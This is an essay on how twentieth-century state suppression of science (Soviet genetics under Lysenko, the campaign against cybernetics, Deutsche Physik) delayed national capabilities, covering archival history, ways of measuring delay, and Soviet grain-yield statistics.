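# What state suppression of scientific fields did to later national capabilities

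## What counts as suppression, and how a delay is measured

State suppression of science is government action that stops or cripples a field of research by banning its ideas, removing its people, or ending its teaching, publishing or contacts abroad. It happened many times in the twentieth century, and historians return most often to three cases: the Soviet ban on genetics, the Soviet campaign against cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies), and the attack on modern physics and physicists in Nazi Germany. These governments wanted science for harvests, industry or war, so it matters practically, as well as morally, how much the suppression delayed the country in acquiring a particular ability. An answer in years would interest people now debating legal limits on artificial intelligence research, but it depends heavily on definitions and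 on the year of measurement.

### The main cases in outline

Soviet genetics was strong in the 1920s. The botanist Nikolai Vavilov collected seeds on five continents and ran a national network of breeding stations, and American geneticists came to work in Soviet laboratories. In the 1930s the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who denied that genes exist and held that plants pass on traits they acquire during life, won Stalin's favour by promising quick gains in yield. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) reports that the state shot many geneticists and agronomists between 1936 and 1938 and arrested Vavilov in 1940 (he starved to death in prison in 1943), but that other geneticists kept teaching and doing research until 1948. That August, at a session of the Soviet agricultural academy (VASKhNIL), Lysenko condemned genetics with Stalin's approval, and the ban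 became general. Physics institutes began to house genetics laboratories in 1956–57. Lysenko lost state backing when the party removed Nikita Khrushchev in October 1964.

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics in a 1948 book. In May 1950 Boris Agapov, science editor of the Soviet *Literary Gazette*, published a scornful article on American enthusiasm for thinking machines (*How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*, Nautilus, 2015). Journalists, philosophers and psychologists then denounced cybernetics in the early 1950s as a pseudo-science and a form of imperialist ideology. But four months before Agapov's article, the Soviet government had ordered two large digital computers by secret decree (Gerovitch, *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War*, 2001). The campaign faded after Stalin's death in 1953, and from about 1955 officials embraced the field they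 had condemned.

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a civil service law that drove Jewish and politically unwanted scholars out of German universities. Two Nobel laureates, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, promoted *Deutsche Physik* ("German physics"), a movement that rejected relativity and quantum theory as "Jewish" science. Lenard's textbook, also called *Deutsche Physik*, went through many editions between 1936 and 1944 (Physik Journal, 2012). Stark became president of the main research-funding body and of the national standards institute, but he had powerful enemies in the party and lost the first post in 1936 and the second in 1939 (Hoffmann and Walker, *The German Physical Society Under National Socialism*, 2004). An SS weekly attacked the quantum physicist Werner Heisenberg as a "White Jew" in 1937, and in 1938 the German Physical Society made its remaining Jewish members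 resign. During the war the established physicists, including Heisenberg, had better patrons in the regime than Stark did.

### Four things a state can do to a field

A government can ban a field's ideas, remove its people, cut its contacts with foreign colleagues, or keep its work secret. These measures do different kinds of damage, so it helps to look for cases where one of them dominates.

After August 1948 the Soviet authorities withdrew and destroyed biology textbooks, destroyed laboratory stocks of mutant organisms, and dismissed teachers who had defended genetics, all to remove a set of ideas. From 1933 Germany did nearly the reverse, expelling people but for the most part keeping the physics. The civil service law applied to all state employees, and Walker, in *The German Physical Society under National Socialism in Context*, finds no coordinated attempt by the Nazi leadership to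 alter science. Relativity never disappeared from the German journals, and physicists went on citing Einstein and other émigrés.

The cleanest evidence on foreign contacts comes from the First World War and the boycott of German and Austrian scientists that followed, which sharply cut international exchange. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that citations to recent foreign work, the production of basic science and its use in new technology all fell. Under secrecy, the state keeps a capability but denies it to everyone else. The first Soviet digital computers, for example, worked almost entirely on nuclear weapons, missiles and missile defence, which left little machine time for civilian users.

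War does some of the same damage to science as suppression. Ganguli and Waldinger's *War and Science in Ukraine* attributes the damage to lost people, destroyed buildings and reduced foreign cooperation. Economists can therefore study the effects of removing and isolating scientists in places where no government has called their field false. Nobody has a comparable set of cases in which a government banned ideas and did nothing else.

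Most cases combine several forms of suppression. Early in 1937 the Soviet authorities closed the Moscow Medical Genetics Institute and imprisoned its director, Solomon Levit, whom they later shot. They also cancelled the international genetics congress due in Moscow that year. In *Human genetics in troubled times and places*, Harper (2017) reasonably treats these events as one story, because when a country loses its institutes, leading scientists and foreign visitors within about a year, historians cannot tell how many years of delay each loss caused. The same problem arises with Soviet computing, where ideological attacks discouraged the use of computers in biology and sociology while military secrecy kept civilian users away from the machines.

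Social pressure among scientists does not count as state suppression here. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* uses the term "soft censorship" for ostracism, public shaming and double standards in hiring or publishing, which can silence a person without a government order.

### The reason for the ban, and what the ban affects

Suppression is ideological when the government justifies it by saying that a field's ideas conflict with official doctrine or come from an enemy class, race or country. A research restriction is a limit set by law or agreement because people expect the research to cause harm, whether or not anyone thinks its findings are false.

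A field may recover more slowly if the state called it false than if the state only restricted it. *"Ideologically Correct" Science* (Gordin, Grunden and colleagues, 2003) describes a recurring pattern in which a state purges unacceptable scientists, enlists acceptable ones, trains new ones and finally expects a new kind of science from them. A government that calls a field false tends to put something in its place, and the people who practise the replacement have careers to defend. Lysenko's followers still ran the agricultural academy and many agricultural schools after 1964, and the official who had chaired the August 1948 session was the academy's president from 1965 to 1978. A restriction that leaves a field empty creates no such group, so recovery might be quicker. That is a guess from the mechanism, though, and a restriction that lasts long enough will also leave the field without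 trained people.

The two are harder to separate in practice. When Lysenko appealed to Stalin in October 1947, he accused genetics of serving eugenics and racism as well as of being useless to farmers, and the first charge is an argument from harm. Some early Soviet geneticists had indeed taken an interest in eugenics, and Harper gives this as one reason why human genetics was attacked early.

Damage to research output is also distinct from damage to national capability. Research output is what scientists publish, while national capability is what a country can do with a science, such as breed crops, build computers or make weapons. Either can be strong while the other is weak. At the August 1948 session the breeder Pavel Luk'ianenko, who had produced a rust-resistant wheat by genetic methods, attributed it to Lysenko's school. Anyone counting Soviet genetics papers would miss that wheat.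 Conversely, a country may publish respectably in a field and still fail to turn the work into machines or harvests. Capability can also survive for one use and vanish for another, as it did in Soviet computing, so a claim that the Soviet Union fell behind in computers should specify the use.

### Delay and the counterfactual

Delay here means how many years later a country reaches a given level of capability than it would have without the suppression. Nobody observed that counterfactual, so every estimate of delay is partly an estimate of when the country would otherwise have reached that level.

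An example with invented numbers shows how the arithmetic goes. Suppose that a country left alone would advance one step a year in some capability, say the yield of its best wheat. In year 0 the government stops the field, and for 15 years there is no progress at all. Left alone, the country would have completed any given number of steps in the same number of years, so its delay at any date is the years elapsed minus the steps completed. After the ban ends, recovery can follow one of these patterns:

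- (a) Full recovery. The country copies from abroad and advances 1.5 steps a year until it is back on the path it would have followed.
- (b) Fixed lag. It advances at the old rate of one step a year and never makes up the lost time.
- (c) Widening lag. It manages only 0.8 steps a year, perhaps because the ban removed the teachers of the next generation.

| Years since the ban began | (a) Full recovery | (b) Fixed lag | (c) Widening lag |
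|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 25 | 10 | 15 | 17 |
| 35 | 5 | 15 | 19 |
| 45 | 0 | 15 | 21 |
| 55 | 0 | 15 | 23 |

*Delay in years; all figures invented.*

The delay is 15 years when the ban ends, whatever happens next. Ten years later, the fixed lag and the widening lag differ by two years, too little to detect in real data on harvests or computers. Saying that the ban caused a 15-year delay therefore means little without the date of measurement. Even a country that recovers fully has lost something, since by year 45 its yearly shortfalls add up to 60 per cent of those of the country with the fixed lag.

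*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) found that German science's loss of output after wartime bombing was temporary, while the loss after the dismissal of scientists persisted.

The table treats the counterfactual as known, but most disputes begin with disagreement over it. Suppose the wheat country would have advanced only 0.8 steps a year even without the ban, because its farms were badly run, while the leading foreign country advanced one. If the wheat country then follows pattern (c), it is 21 years behind the leader in year 45. The ban explains 15 of those years and the badly run farms explain the other 6. Using the foreign leader as the counterfactual would wrongly attribute all 21 years to the ban.

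Contemporaries usually reported gaps of this sort, between one country and another. In September 1950 Mikhail Lavrent'ev, director of the main computing institute in Moscow, told his staff that Soviet computing lagged 10 to 15 years behind American computing, while urging them to hurry. The campaign against cybernetics can't have caused this lag, because it was only months old. The figure also looks too large as an estimate of the gap, because the American electronic machines he wanted to match dated from the 1940s, and a small team in Kiev had a stored-program computer working by December 1951.

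Comparing a country with others can also understate its loss. According to Harper, Soviet researchers in the 1930s were at least 20 years ahead of Western ones in some techniques for preparing human chromosomes. If the Soviet Union had been level with the West in those techniques when the ban ended, a comparison at that date would have shown no gap, even though the country would have lost its lead.

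Even the length of a suppression is open to argument. The suppression of Soviet genetics lasted 16 years if counted from the August 1948 session to Lysenko's fall, or 24 if counted from Vavilov's arrest. Harper describes Soviet genetics as almost non-existent for the 25 years after the purges of the late 1930s, whereas Borinskaya and colleagues say it survived in schools and laboratories until 1948. Much of the difference is probably because Harper writes about human genetics, which the state destroyed first.

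### What each kind of evidence can establish

Historians can use archives to establish who ordered what, when, and for what stated reason, and whether anyone obeyed. They can seldom tell from the files how the field would otherwise have developed. Farm and publication statistics measure output, such as tonnes per hectare or papers per year, but harvests also depend on weather, fertiliser and how farms are organised.

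Natural experiments come closest to measuring causal effects. The researcher finds an outside event that affected some groups of scientists more than others, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work, and uses the less affected groups to estimate what would have happened without it. Because the method compares groups within the same scientific community, it misses any harm that affected all of them equally. Most of these studies also measure published papers, so linking their results to crops or weapons takes further argument.

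Comparing fields under the same regime, such as Soviet genetics and Soviet nuclear physics, helps to explain why a government ruined one science and sheltered another, though the fields differ in many other ways. Memoirs and studies of émigrés are often the only evidence of what people kept alive in private, including tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by working together and never fully write down. These sources over-represent people who survived and stayed in science. Studies of deliberate research restrictions are the closest to present policy, but they cover measures far milder than a Stalinist ban, so their results may not apply to a complete ban.

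There are too few cases for an average delay to mean anything, whatever method is used to measure it. Siegelbaum, in *Lysenkoism in Biology*, counts five occasions between 1947 and 1951 when the Communist Party settled a scholarly dispute by intervening, and the outcome was much less clear-cut in philosophy, linguistics, physiology and political economy than in biology.

Other causes were also at work in every case. Soviet agriculture went through forced collectivisation, a famine in 1932–33 that killed about 6 million people, and a postwar famine that killed about 2 million, all of which would have held down harvests however good the country's geneticists were. In 1942 Carl Ramsauer, who chaired the German Physical Society, warned the education minister that German physics had lost its lead over American physics. He blamed the neglect and defamation of theoretical physics, but also thin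 university budgets, appointments that ignored merit, and the fading appeal of an academic career. Lenard and Stark contributed to some of these problems but can't have caused all of them. Ramsauer was also campaigning for support from the armed forces. Gordin and colleagues call such cases "overdetermined", meaning that more than one explanation would suffice.

People remember disasters better than bans that failed. Gordin and colleagues regard Lysenkoism and Deutsche Physik as the classic examples of suppression but untypical of science under their regimes, and they point to many ideological campaigns that did little harm. Soviet ideologists planned a session to condemn quantum physics and relativity, but it was cancelled because nuclear research had military value. A cancelled meeting leads to few dismissals or memoirs, so a list of cases drawn from the best-known histories will overstate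 the usual damage. Such a list can also understate the damage, because a line of work that a government discouraged before anyone became known for it leaves no victims to write about. Gordin and colleagues write that "we will never know" what research American scientists might have done in the Cold War without the pull of the national security state.

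## Archival evidence: the ban on genetics in the Soviet Union

Historians can follow the closing of Soviet genetics in 1948 almost day by day, because they have Stalin's letters, the dates of his appointments, the ministry's orders and a verbatim record of the decisive meeting. Much of this became available only after the Soviet archives opened. Kojevnikov (1997) points out that before then, scholars had studied the views of the geneticists and of Lysenko's camp in some detail but could only guess at the motives of Stalin's leadership. These records are good evidence of how strong the field was, who closed it and how many people lost their posts, but historians cannot learn from them how far Soviet genetics would have gone without the ban. The date when the ban ended is harder to establish.

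### A strong field, already under pressure

The English geneticist William Bateson visited Russia in 1925 and, according to Harper, was amazed by the scale of Vavilov's organisation, which had 400 research stations and around 20,000 workers. Vavilov travelled to about 50 countries. In January 1929, more than 2,000 people came to a congress of geneticists and breeders in Leningrad, and the country's leaders sent telegrams of welcome. By 1930 Vavilov was president of the agricultural academy, director of both the national plant institute and the Institute of Genetics, and a member of the Central Executive Committee, formally the highest body of the Soviet state. In February 1930 he wrote to Theodosius Dobzhansky, a Russian colleague in the United States, that "the need for geneticists is great."

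Soviet geneticists also did original theoretical work. In 1927 Nikolai Kol'tsov, founder of the Institute of Experimental Biology in Moscow, proposed that each chromosome contains one giant molecule made of two mirror-image strands, and that each strand rebuilds its partner when the cell divides. *Stalin and the Swindlers in Science* (Soyfer, 2014) reports that Kol'tsov published the idea in Russian and German and sent copies abroad, but chemists of the time could not imagine molecules that long and nobody took it up. James Watson and Francis Crick proposed their double helix in 1953.

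The state began to interfere with genetics before Lysenko became influential. In 1929 the police arrested Sergei Chetverikov, who ran the genetics department in Kol'tsov's institute. Within about a year Kol'tsov shut down the Russian Eugenics Society, which mostly studied human heredity, and its journal, without any visible order from above. In December 1929 he warned a colleague that officials meant to put their own people on the editorial boards of scientific journals. A secret order then told libraries to take Western works on genetics and eugenics off the open shelves and to cut pages listing such works out of periodicals. The Academy of Sciences library in Leningrad had until the end of 1932 to finish. A counterfactual that extends the growth of the 1920s is therefore probably too generous, because the political conditions for that growth were already disappearing.

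### Lysenko's offer

Stalin's forced collectivisation of farms, begun in the late 1920s, led to an agricultural crisis and hunger, and officials wanted quick results from scientists. Lysenko, a young agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, was then studying how low temperatures affect the growth of wheat, cotton and other crops at one of the plant institute's stations in Azerbaijan. *Why dogma into science won't go*, a Times Higher Education review of Nils Roll-Hansen's history of the affair, quotes an early visitor to the station who found Lysenko talented and fearless but uneducated, and thought he saw himself as "a new Messiah of biological science".

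Lysenko made his name with vernalization. Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn because the plant needs a spell of cold before it will form grain, but in a hard winter with little snow much of it may die. In vernalization, the grower moistens and chills the seed to supply that cold in advance, then sows it in spring like a spring variety. Researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had already studied the effect, and none had found that it raised yields.

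Vernalization had sensible uses. The historian Kirill Rossianov said at a Moscow meeting in 2023 that it could help in regions with little snow, and that Vavilov welcomed it because it let breeders cross plants with different origins and growing seasons (reported in Belozerov (2024), *Round Table on the 75th Anniversary of the August 1948 Session*). Rossianov regards this early work as scientific and Lysenko's later views as pseudoscience. Lysenko also claimed that vernalization would greatly increase harvests in general and that plants would pass the change on to their offspring. Geneticists already knew that the claim about inheritance was false. On yields, four leading specialists advised in November 1929 that the government should test the technique thoroughly before introducing it widely.

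Vavilov had planned his plant-breeding research for the long term, but in 1931 officials ordered that it be put to immediate use. Lysenko promised new crop varieties in two to three years, while geneticists promised them in four to five. He gathered his evidence on collective farms, where nobody followed experimental procedure, rather than at research stations. *Exploring the nature of science through courage and purpose* attributes Vavilov's loss of standing to Stalin's impatience with the slow pace of plant breeding. Vavilov had thought his position secure. After the famine of 1932–33, the agriculture commissar asked Vavilov to give Lysenko every assistance, and Borinskaya and colleagues say that he did so in good faith.

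By 1935 it was clear that vernalization took far too much labour and could damage the seed's ability to germinate. Lysenko blamed enemies for these problems. By then he was working with an ideologist, Isai Prezent, who headed the Society of Marxist Biologists, and together they turned the farm techniques into a general doctrine. According to this doctrine, genes did not exist and breeders could change a plant's heredity by "retraining" it in new conditions. Lysenko and Prezent named the doctrine after Ivan Michurin, a popular fruit breeder who had just died and whose main ideas had nothing in common with theirs.

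Some historians think critics failed to stop Lysenko at this stage because he drowned out the agronomists' objections by accusing classical genetics of being useless to farmers. Rossianov mentioned another possible reason, that geneticists with no connection to agriculture kept their criticism mild because they were open to the same accusation.

### The purges

Vavilov lost the presidency of the agricultural academy in 1935. In April 1937, during the Great Purge, Lysenko complained at a meeting of the academy's leadership that it supported his work poorly. Soon afterwards the state shot the academy's president, Aleksandr Muralov, and his two deputies. Between 1936 and 1938 it shot 12 of the 52 academicians on false charges. The purge killed people in every profession, so the dispute over genetics can't account for all 12 deaths, but the purge left Lysenko in control of the academy, and he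 became its president in 1938.

In June 1939 Lysenko and Prezent sent an official complaint to Viacheslav Molotov, the head of the government. They accused Vavilov of making anti-Soviet statements and trying to give the impression that the country persecuted science. The police arrested him in 1940, and Borinskaya and colleagues trace the arrest to this complaint. He died of starvation in prison early in 1943. Lysenko took over the Institute of Genetics, and the plant institute went to Iohann Eichfeld, a former student of Vavilov who had changed sides. Eichfeld dismissed nearly all of Vavilov's followers.

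Borinskaya and colleagues give partial figures for the plant institute. At least 10 leading researchers were shot or died in prison, 12 survived years of prison or exile, and more than 26 lost their jobs. They conclude that this one institute suffered more than all of Nazi Germany, where the regime murdered 2 biologists and 39 lost their posts for political or racial reasons. The difference in deaths is large, but the totals, about 48 and 41, are too close to be strong evidence for this, especially because the German numbers come from a study of universities and Kaiser Wilhelm Institutes and the Soviet list is incomplete.

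Even so, the purges did not close the field, and biologists kept criticising Lysenko in public. In December 1945 the leaders of the Academy of Sciences, the country's main scientific body, protested against his election to its governing board. After the war biologists and plant breeders sent the party's Central Committee many letters about his intolerance of criticism. Siegelbaum adds that the main Soviet philosophical journal published an article against his approach in 1947.

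### The road to August 1948

Stalin made the decision. Late in 1946 he gave Lysenko 200 grams of branching wheat seed, which Lysenko promised to turn into a crop within two or three years. Lysenko spoke of yields of 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when ordinary wheat yielded 700 to 800. He knew that others had already tried and failed to bring branching wheat into farming.

On 27 October 1947, as criticism of him grew, Trofim Lysenko wrote to Stalin to report on his branched wheat and ask for administrative measures against geneticists. Stalin replied four days later that Michurin's concept was the only scientific one in biology and that its opponents did not deserve long discussion. He promised the party's support.

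Few people can have known of this exchange, because in April 1948 even the head of the Central Committee's science section, Yuri Zhdanov, attacked Lysenko before a gathering of party officials for suppressing other approaches. Zhdanov was a chemist whose father, Andrei, was one of the most powerful men in the party. Lysenko complained to Stalin and offered to resign, and Zhdanov had to write a letter of repentance.

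On 23 July Georgii Malenkov, a senior party secretary, sent the draft of Lysenko's speech to Stalin's dacha. Four days later, at ten past ten in the evening, Malenkov and Lysenko came to Stalin's Kremlin office for his approval, his first visitors there after a ten-day illness (Medvedev (2003), in *Stalin and Lysenko*). Stalin edited the text. His changes supported Lysenko, but he was sceptical of Lysenko's claim that all science has a class character. Because Stalin was less doctrinaire than Lysenko on this point, it is harder to explain the ban purely by Marxist doctrine.

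Siegelbaum says that experts in the party-run scientific disputes of these years could not know in advance which side would win. Borinskaya and colleagues reject the common belief that the geneticists almost succeeded. They say Lysenko was bound to win because the Cold War made scientists with Western friends suspect and Stalin needed someone to blame for the postwar famine. The letters partly reconcile the two views, since Stalin had taken Lysenko's side nine months before the session, while his own officials were still guessing his position. It is less clear whether he had already decided on a ban, because agreeing with Lysenko in a private letter did not commit him to closing laboratories, and he waited until the following summer to act.

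Historians still disagree about the motives for the ban. According to Kojevnikov, the most common interpretation is that the leadership wanted a Marxist or specifically Soviet science and suppressed international science to get it. At the 2023 meeting, Sergei Bagotskii argued that the August session was aimed at Andrei Zhdanov, through his son, and had little to do with genetics. Natalia Kuznetsova objected that it was only the first in a series of such meetings, which the leadership would hardly have organised to remove one politician. In her view, the purpose was to show scientists that they too had to submit to party discipline. Beresten and Sukhomlyn (2026) find that party bodies began to dismantle genetics centres in 1947, in reaction to the difficulties of rebuilding agriculture after the war. If they are right, the August session extended a suppression that had already begun in some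 places.

### The session

About 700 people attended the session in Moscow, which ran from 31 July to 7 August 1948. The published transcript, VASKhNIL's *The Situation in Biological Science* (1948), describes it as a regular session and lists 47 full academicians among the participants. Historians should use the transcript with some care because one of its three editors, Vsevolod Stoletov, supported Lysenko and got a defeated opponent's job that August.

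Lysenko's speech took up the first day. He called any belief in a "substance of heredity" reactionary and idealistic, and he called the inheritance of acquired traits materialistic, which tied each theory of heredity to a political camp. On the second day the participants toured his experimental farm to see the branching wheat. The debate then filled eight sittings, and 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics.

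The eight did not question the achievements of Lysenko's school and asked only for permission to continue genetics alongside it. Two of them, Anton Zhebrak and Sos Alikhanian, warned that a ban would harm agriculture. The physiologist Boris Zavadovskii pointed out that farmers had sown millions of hectares with wheat and rye produced by geneticists. Joseph Rapoport, who worked on chemicals that cause mutations, told the meeting that biology was close to understanding the nature of the gene and that great practical results would follow. The botanist Petr Zhukovskii even offered to accept Lysenko's method if it proved effective in practice.

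The 8 to 48 split among speakers is a poor guide to what Soviet biologists thought. According to Belozerov, only eight defenders of genetics got the chance to speak, and Borinskaya and colleagues count 15 newly appointed members of the academy among the 48 opponents.

In his closing statement, Lysenko announced that the Central Committee had examined and approved his report. After that, criticizing his biology meant criticizing the party. Three of the eight, Zhukovskii, Alikhanian and Il'ia Poliakov, recanted before the session closed, and all the others except Rapoport did so later. The party expelled Rapoport, and he could not return to science for ten years.

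### What the state removed

On 9 August, two days after the session, the Central Committee's Secretariat intervened at the main colleges of agriculture and biology. Stoletov replaced Vasilii Nemchinov, one of the eight, as head of the Timiryazev Agricultural Academy in Moscow, where Lysenko took the chair of genetics and breeding. Prezent became head of the biology faculty at Moscow State University, which dismissed its entire departments of genetics and Darwinism. On 23 August the minister of higher education, Sergei Kaftanov, ordered the dismissal of everyone who had "actively fought against Michurinists" and told universities to rebuild their teaching and research around the new doctrine. By the end of the month the state had printed 200,000 copies of the transcript.

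Officials destroyed textbooks, including two on Darwinism by Ivan Schmalhausen and Aleksandr Paramonov, and mutant stocks, including fruit flies, the standard laboratory animal of genetics. Textbooks can be reprinted, but to replace the mutants, Soviet geneticists would have had to breed them again because they could no longer ask colleagues abroad for them.

Popular accounts often say that more than 3,000 biologists were victims of the campaign, and some describe them as dismissed or imprisoned, without distinguishing the two. Their references lead to Valery Soyfer's *Lysenko and the Tragedy of Soviet Science* (1994) and Vadim Birstein's *The Perversion of Knowledge* (2013). Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed the Academy of Sciences' commission on the history of Soviet genetics, gave a similar estimate, which Borinskaya and colleagues quote. He wrote that 127 teachers, including 66 professors,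 lost their jobs in autumn 1948 alone, and that "several thousands" of people were dismissed, demoted or removed from leading positions after the session.

The figure of 3,000 is believable for people who lost or had to change their posts after August 1948, but wrong for prisoners or deaths. Most of the documented shootings and arrests came earlier, between 1936 and the early 1940s, and Borinskaya and colleagues say that no exact total exists for the geneticists and agronomists whom the state shot. Strunnikov gave a precise number only for teachers, 127, and it may cover only certain institutions or ranks. In the Siberian town of Tomsk alone, more than 50 people lost their positions, and Moscow State University dismissed dozens, which together would make up most of the 127.

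Some scientists did not wait to be dismissed. Chetverikov, who had rebuilt his career in Gorki after his arrest, resigned because he could not renounce genetics. The mycologist Konstantin Murashinskii, the plant physiologist Dmitrii Sabinin and Aleksandr Promptov, a founder of Soviet research on animal behaviour, killed themselves.

The Academy of Sciences lost fewer people than the universities did. Its president was the physicist Sergei Vavilov, Nikolai's brother. Late in August he publicly declared that Lysenko was scientifically correct and promised to eliminate "reactionary" biology. In return, the party let him carry out the purge internally. He wrote in his diary, "Everything is so sad and shameful." The arrangement is hard to judge, but Soviet genetics revived partly inside the Academy, which suggests that the positions he saved had some value.

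The ban also affected scientists who weren't geneticists. Mikhail Zavadovskii, a physiologist, had developed a hormone treatment that made farm animals bear more young. He had also openly sided with the geneticists in the 1930s and got on badly with Lysenko. After the session he lost all his posts and was shut out of science for six years. In 1954, three years before he died, he recovered only a smaller version of his laboratory. Research on human evolution stalled too. In 1948 an official journal told anthropologists to explain human traits by the direct effect of labour on the body and to leave out natural selection. They did not use the modern theory of evolution until the 1970s.

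Plant breeders, by contrast, kept working with fairly little disruption. Ol'ga Elina, another speaker at the 2023 meeting, found that they continued to publish, defend dissertations and win state prizes. They relied on long-term selection and made little use of genetic methods until the 1950s, so they could justify their work by citing Michurin and party decrees, often without mentioning Lysenko. Some dismissed geneticists retrained as breeders.

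### The slow end

Lysenko's protection began to weaken while Stalin was alive. In 1951 the party expelled Prezent. In 1952 a botanical journal printed, with Stalin's permission, Nikolai Turbin's attack on Lysenko's theory of species. Turbin owed his chair at Leningrad State University to the ban, having replaced the dismissed geneticist Mikhail Lobashev. After Stalin died in March 1953, Lysenko again promised large harvests, and Khrushchev believed him.

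For the next eleven years the government tolerated both genetics and its chief opponent, Lysenko. Leningrad State University took back biologists it had expelled. In 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter to the party leadership against Lysenko's dominance. He lost the presidency of the agricultural academy but remained Khrushchev's personal adviser. Genetics laboratories opened in physics institutes, and the Academy of Sciences set up an Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk, but criticising Lysenko was still unsafe. When the party removed Khrushchev in October 1964, Lysenko lost his backing, and genetics returned to the general curriculum.

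Some writers have told the Lysenko affair as a rise and fall. *Science* ran an article called "The Rise and Fall of Lysenko" in 1965, and Zhores Medvedev gave his 1969 book almost the same title. Michael Gordin objects to this framing. In *Lysenko unemployed* (2018), he uses archives in Russia and the United States to re-examine the "ending" within the wider system of Soviet science. He dates the official ban on genetics from 1948 to 1965, but argues that a state which drops a false theory must also dismantle the institutions built on it.

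The Soviet government did not remove Lysenko's followers from their posts. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the August session, was president of the agricultural academy until 1978. Others kept control of departments and faculties, and several universities were led by Lysenko's followers. They also continued to teach, so a student who entered an agricultural college in 1970 could learn biology from someone who had got the job because of the ban.

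How long the suppression lasted therefore depends on which aspect of it is meant. The dates below, all from Borinskaya and colleagues, range from four to almost forty years after the session.

| Event | Date | Years after August 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| A botanical journal prints criticism of Lysenko | 1952 | 4 |
| Leningrad students hear lectures on genetics again | 1955 | 7 |
| Physics institutes open genetics laboratories | 1956–57 | 8–9 |
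| Lobashev publishes the first genetics textbook since the session | 1963 | 15 |
| Lysenko loses state backing | 1964 | 16 |
| Lobanov leaves the presidency of the agricultural academy | 1978 | 30 |
| The tacit ban on criticising Lysenko lapses | mid-1980s | about 37 |

The year 1964 still matters under Gordin's argument, because geneticists could work openly after it, and many did. Research laboratories were suppressed for perhaps eight years, then worked at a low level and under threat for another eight. Suppression lasted much longer in agricultural teaching, which trained farm advisers, and teaching is probably the slower route back to national capability.

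The most recent evidence for Gordin's emphasis on institutions comes from twenty-first-century Russia, where several writers have tried to restore Lysenko's reputation. Pyotr Kononkov, a vegetable grower who studied under Lysenko, published a book in 2014 that credits his teacher with saving the country from famine, and the Ministry of Culture helped pay for it. Borinskaya and colleagues, who fiercely oppose this revival, observe that the writers involved all learned biology from textbooks by Lysenko's followers and began their careers in institutes controlled by those followers or their students.

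## Farm and publication statistics: what the ban on genetics cost

Farm statistics do not support two popular claims about the damage done by the Soviet ban on genetics, though some crops did suffer. Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, repeats a common saying that Stalin and Lysenko set Soviet agronomy back 50 years. According to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston radio series, millions starved as Stalin put Lysenko's ideas into practice. The ban harmed biology more than farming, but there are fewer figures for biology.

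### Grain yields

The official Soviet yields are nearly useless for the years when Lysenko had most power. Under a decree of December 1932, state commissions estimated the harvest by cutting sample square metres of the standing crop, so the totals included grain that farms later lost in reaping, carting and storage. In 1952 Malenkov relied on inflated yields when he told a party congress that the country had solved its grain problem once and for all. Khrushchev had the statistical office publish actual harvests from the late 1950s, and economists and historians have largely accepted them, according to Zelenin's *N.S. Khrushchev's Agrarian Policy and Agriculture in the USSR* (2012). These figures still count damp and dirty grain at full weight, so Western analysts often subtracted about a tenth.

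| Years | Average grain yield (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|
| 1946–50 | 0.67 |
| 1951–55 | 0.80 |
| 1956–60 | 1.01 |
| 1961–65 | 1.02 |
| 1966–70 | 1.37 |
| 1971–75 | 1.47 |
| 1976–80 | 1.60 |

*Official Soviet figures for all grains, as revised after Stalin.*

Grain yields rose by half between the late 1940s and the late 1950s, while Lysenko's biology was official doctrine, although much of that was recovery from the war. They then stayed flat until his fall and rose by a third in the next five years. Genetics returned too late to explain this second rise. A breeder needs about ten years to make a new wheat, test it and multiply the seed, so most of the varieties that farmers sowed in 1966–70 came from crosses made while Lysenko was still in favour. The government that replaced Khrushchev also raised grain prices in 1965 and spent more on fertiliser and machinery.

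Lewontin and Levins (1976), two American Marxist biologists, used farm statistics in *The Problem of Lysenkoism* to ask whether Lysenko had harmed Soviet farming at all. They found no sign that he had held back wheat, the most important crop, though they thought his use of philosophy pernicious. Their result is a useful check on claims of greater harm, but rising yields don't show how much faster they would have risen if geneticists had been able to work.

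Comparing Soviet yields with Canadian ones helps a little. Canada is a fairer comparison than Iowa or France because most Soviet cropland has roughly the climate of Canada and the northern Great Plains (Diamond 1977). Canadian farmers harvested roughly 1.4 tonnes of wheat per hectare in 1961–65 and 1.9 in 1976–80. Soviet grain yields therefore rose from under three-quarters of the Canadian level to somewhat over four-fifths. The comparison is crude because it sets all Soviet grain against Canadian wheat alone. The gap also predates Lysenko. Just before the First World War, Russian farmers harvested 0.7 to 0.8 tonnes of grain per hectare, while Canadian wheat growers already harvested well over a tonne.

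Soviet farming had many problems besides the ban on genetics. Between 1949 and 1952 the average tax on a peasant household's private plot rose from 419 to 528 roubles, and some owners slaughtered animals or felled fruit trees to avoid paying. Khrushchev told the Central Committee in September 1953 that livestock numbers were still at about their pre-revolutionary level, a passage he left out of the printed speech. Zelenin blames the later stagnation on poor decisions about crops and farm administration and on the movement of people to the cities. The country began importing grain in the early 1960s. In 1975 Time reported that Soviet farms still lacked fertiliser and that their managers, long chosen for political reliability, knew little about soil conservation or pest control.

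Lysenko harmed farming directly through his advice. In 1954 Khrushchev began ploughing up the dry steppe of Kazakhstan, the "virgin lands". Specialists in dry farming, among them the field experimenter Terentii Mal'tsev, recommended shallow tillage, perennial grasses and leaving part of the land fallow. Khrushchev favoured Lysenko's advice to "plow deep, turning good furrows", which exposes dry soil to the wind. Lysenko also held that plants of one species do not compete with each other, so he told foresters to plant tree seedlings in tight clusters. *Getting Started on Lysenkoism* (Young, 1978) repeats an estimate that this cost about a billion roubles. These losses came from Lysenko's doctrine rather than from the ban on genetics. A government could have adopted either without the other, and the national yield figures can't be used to separate their effects.

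### What the breeders did

Lysenko promised 15,000 kilograms per hectare from branching wheat, when the usual yield was 700 to 800. Borinskaya and colleagues put the best yield for ordinary Soviet wheat, in exceptionally favourable conditions, at about 2,000. No country averages 15,000 kilograms today, and the branching wheat never became a commercial crop.

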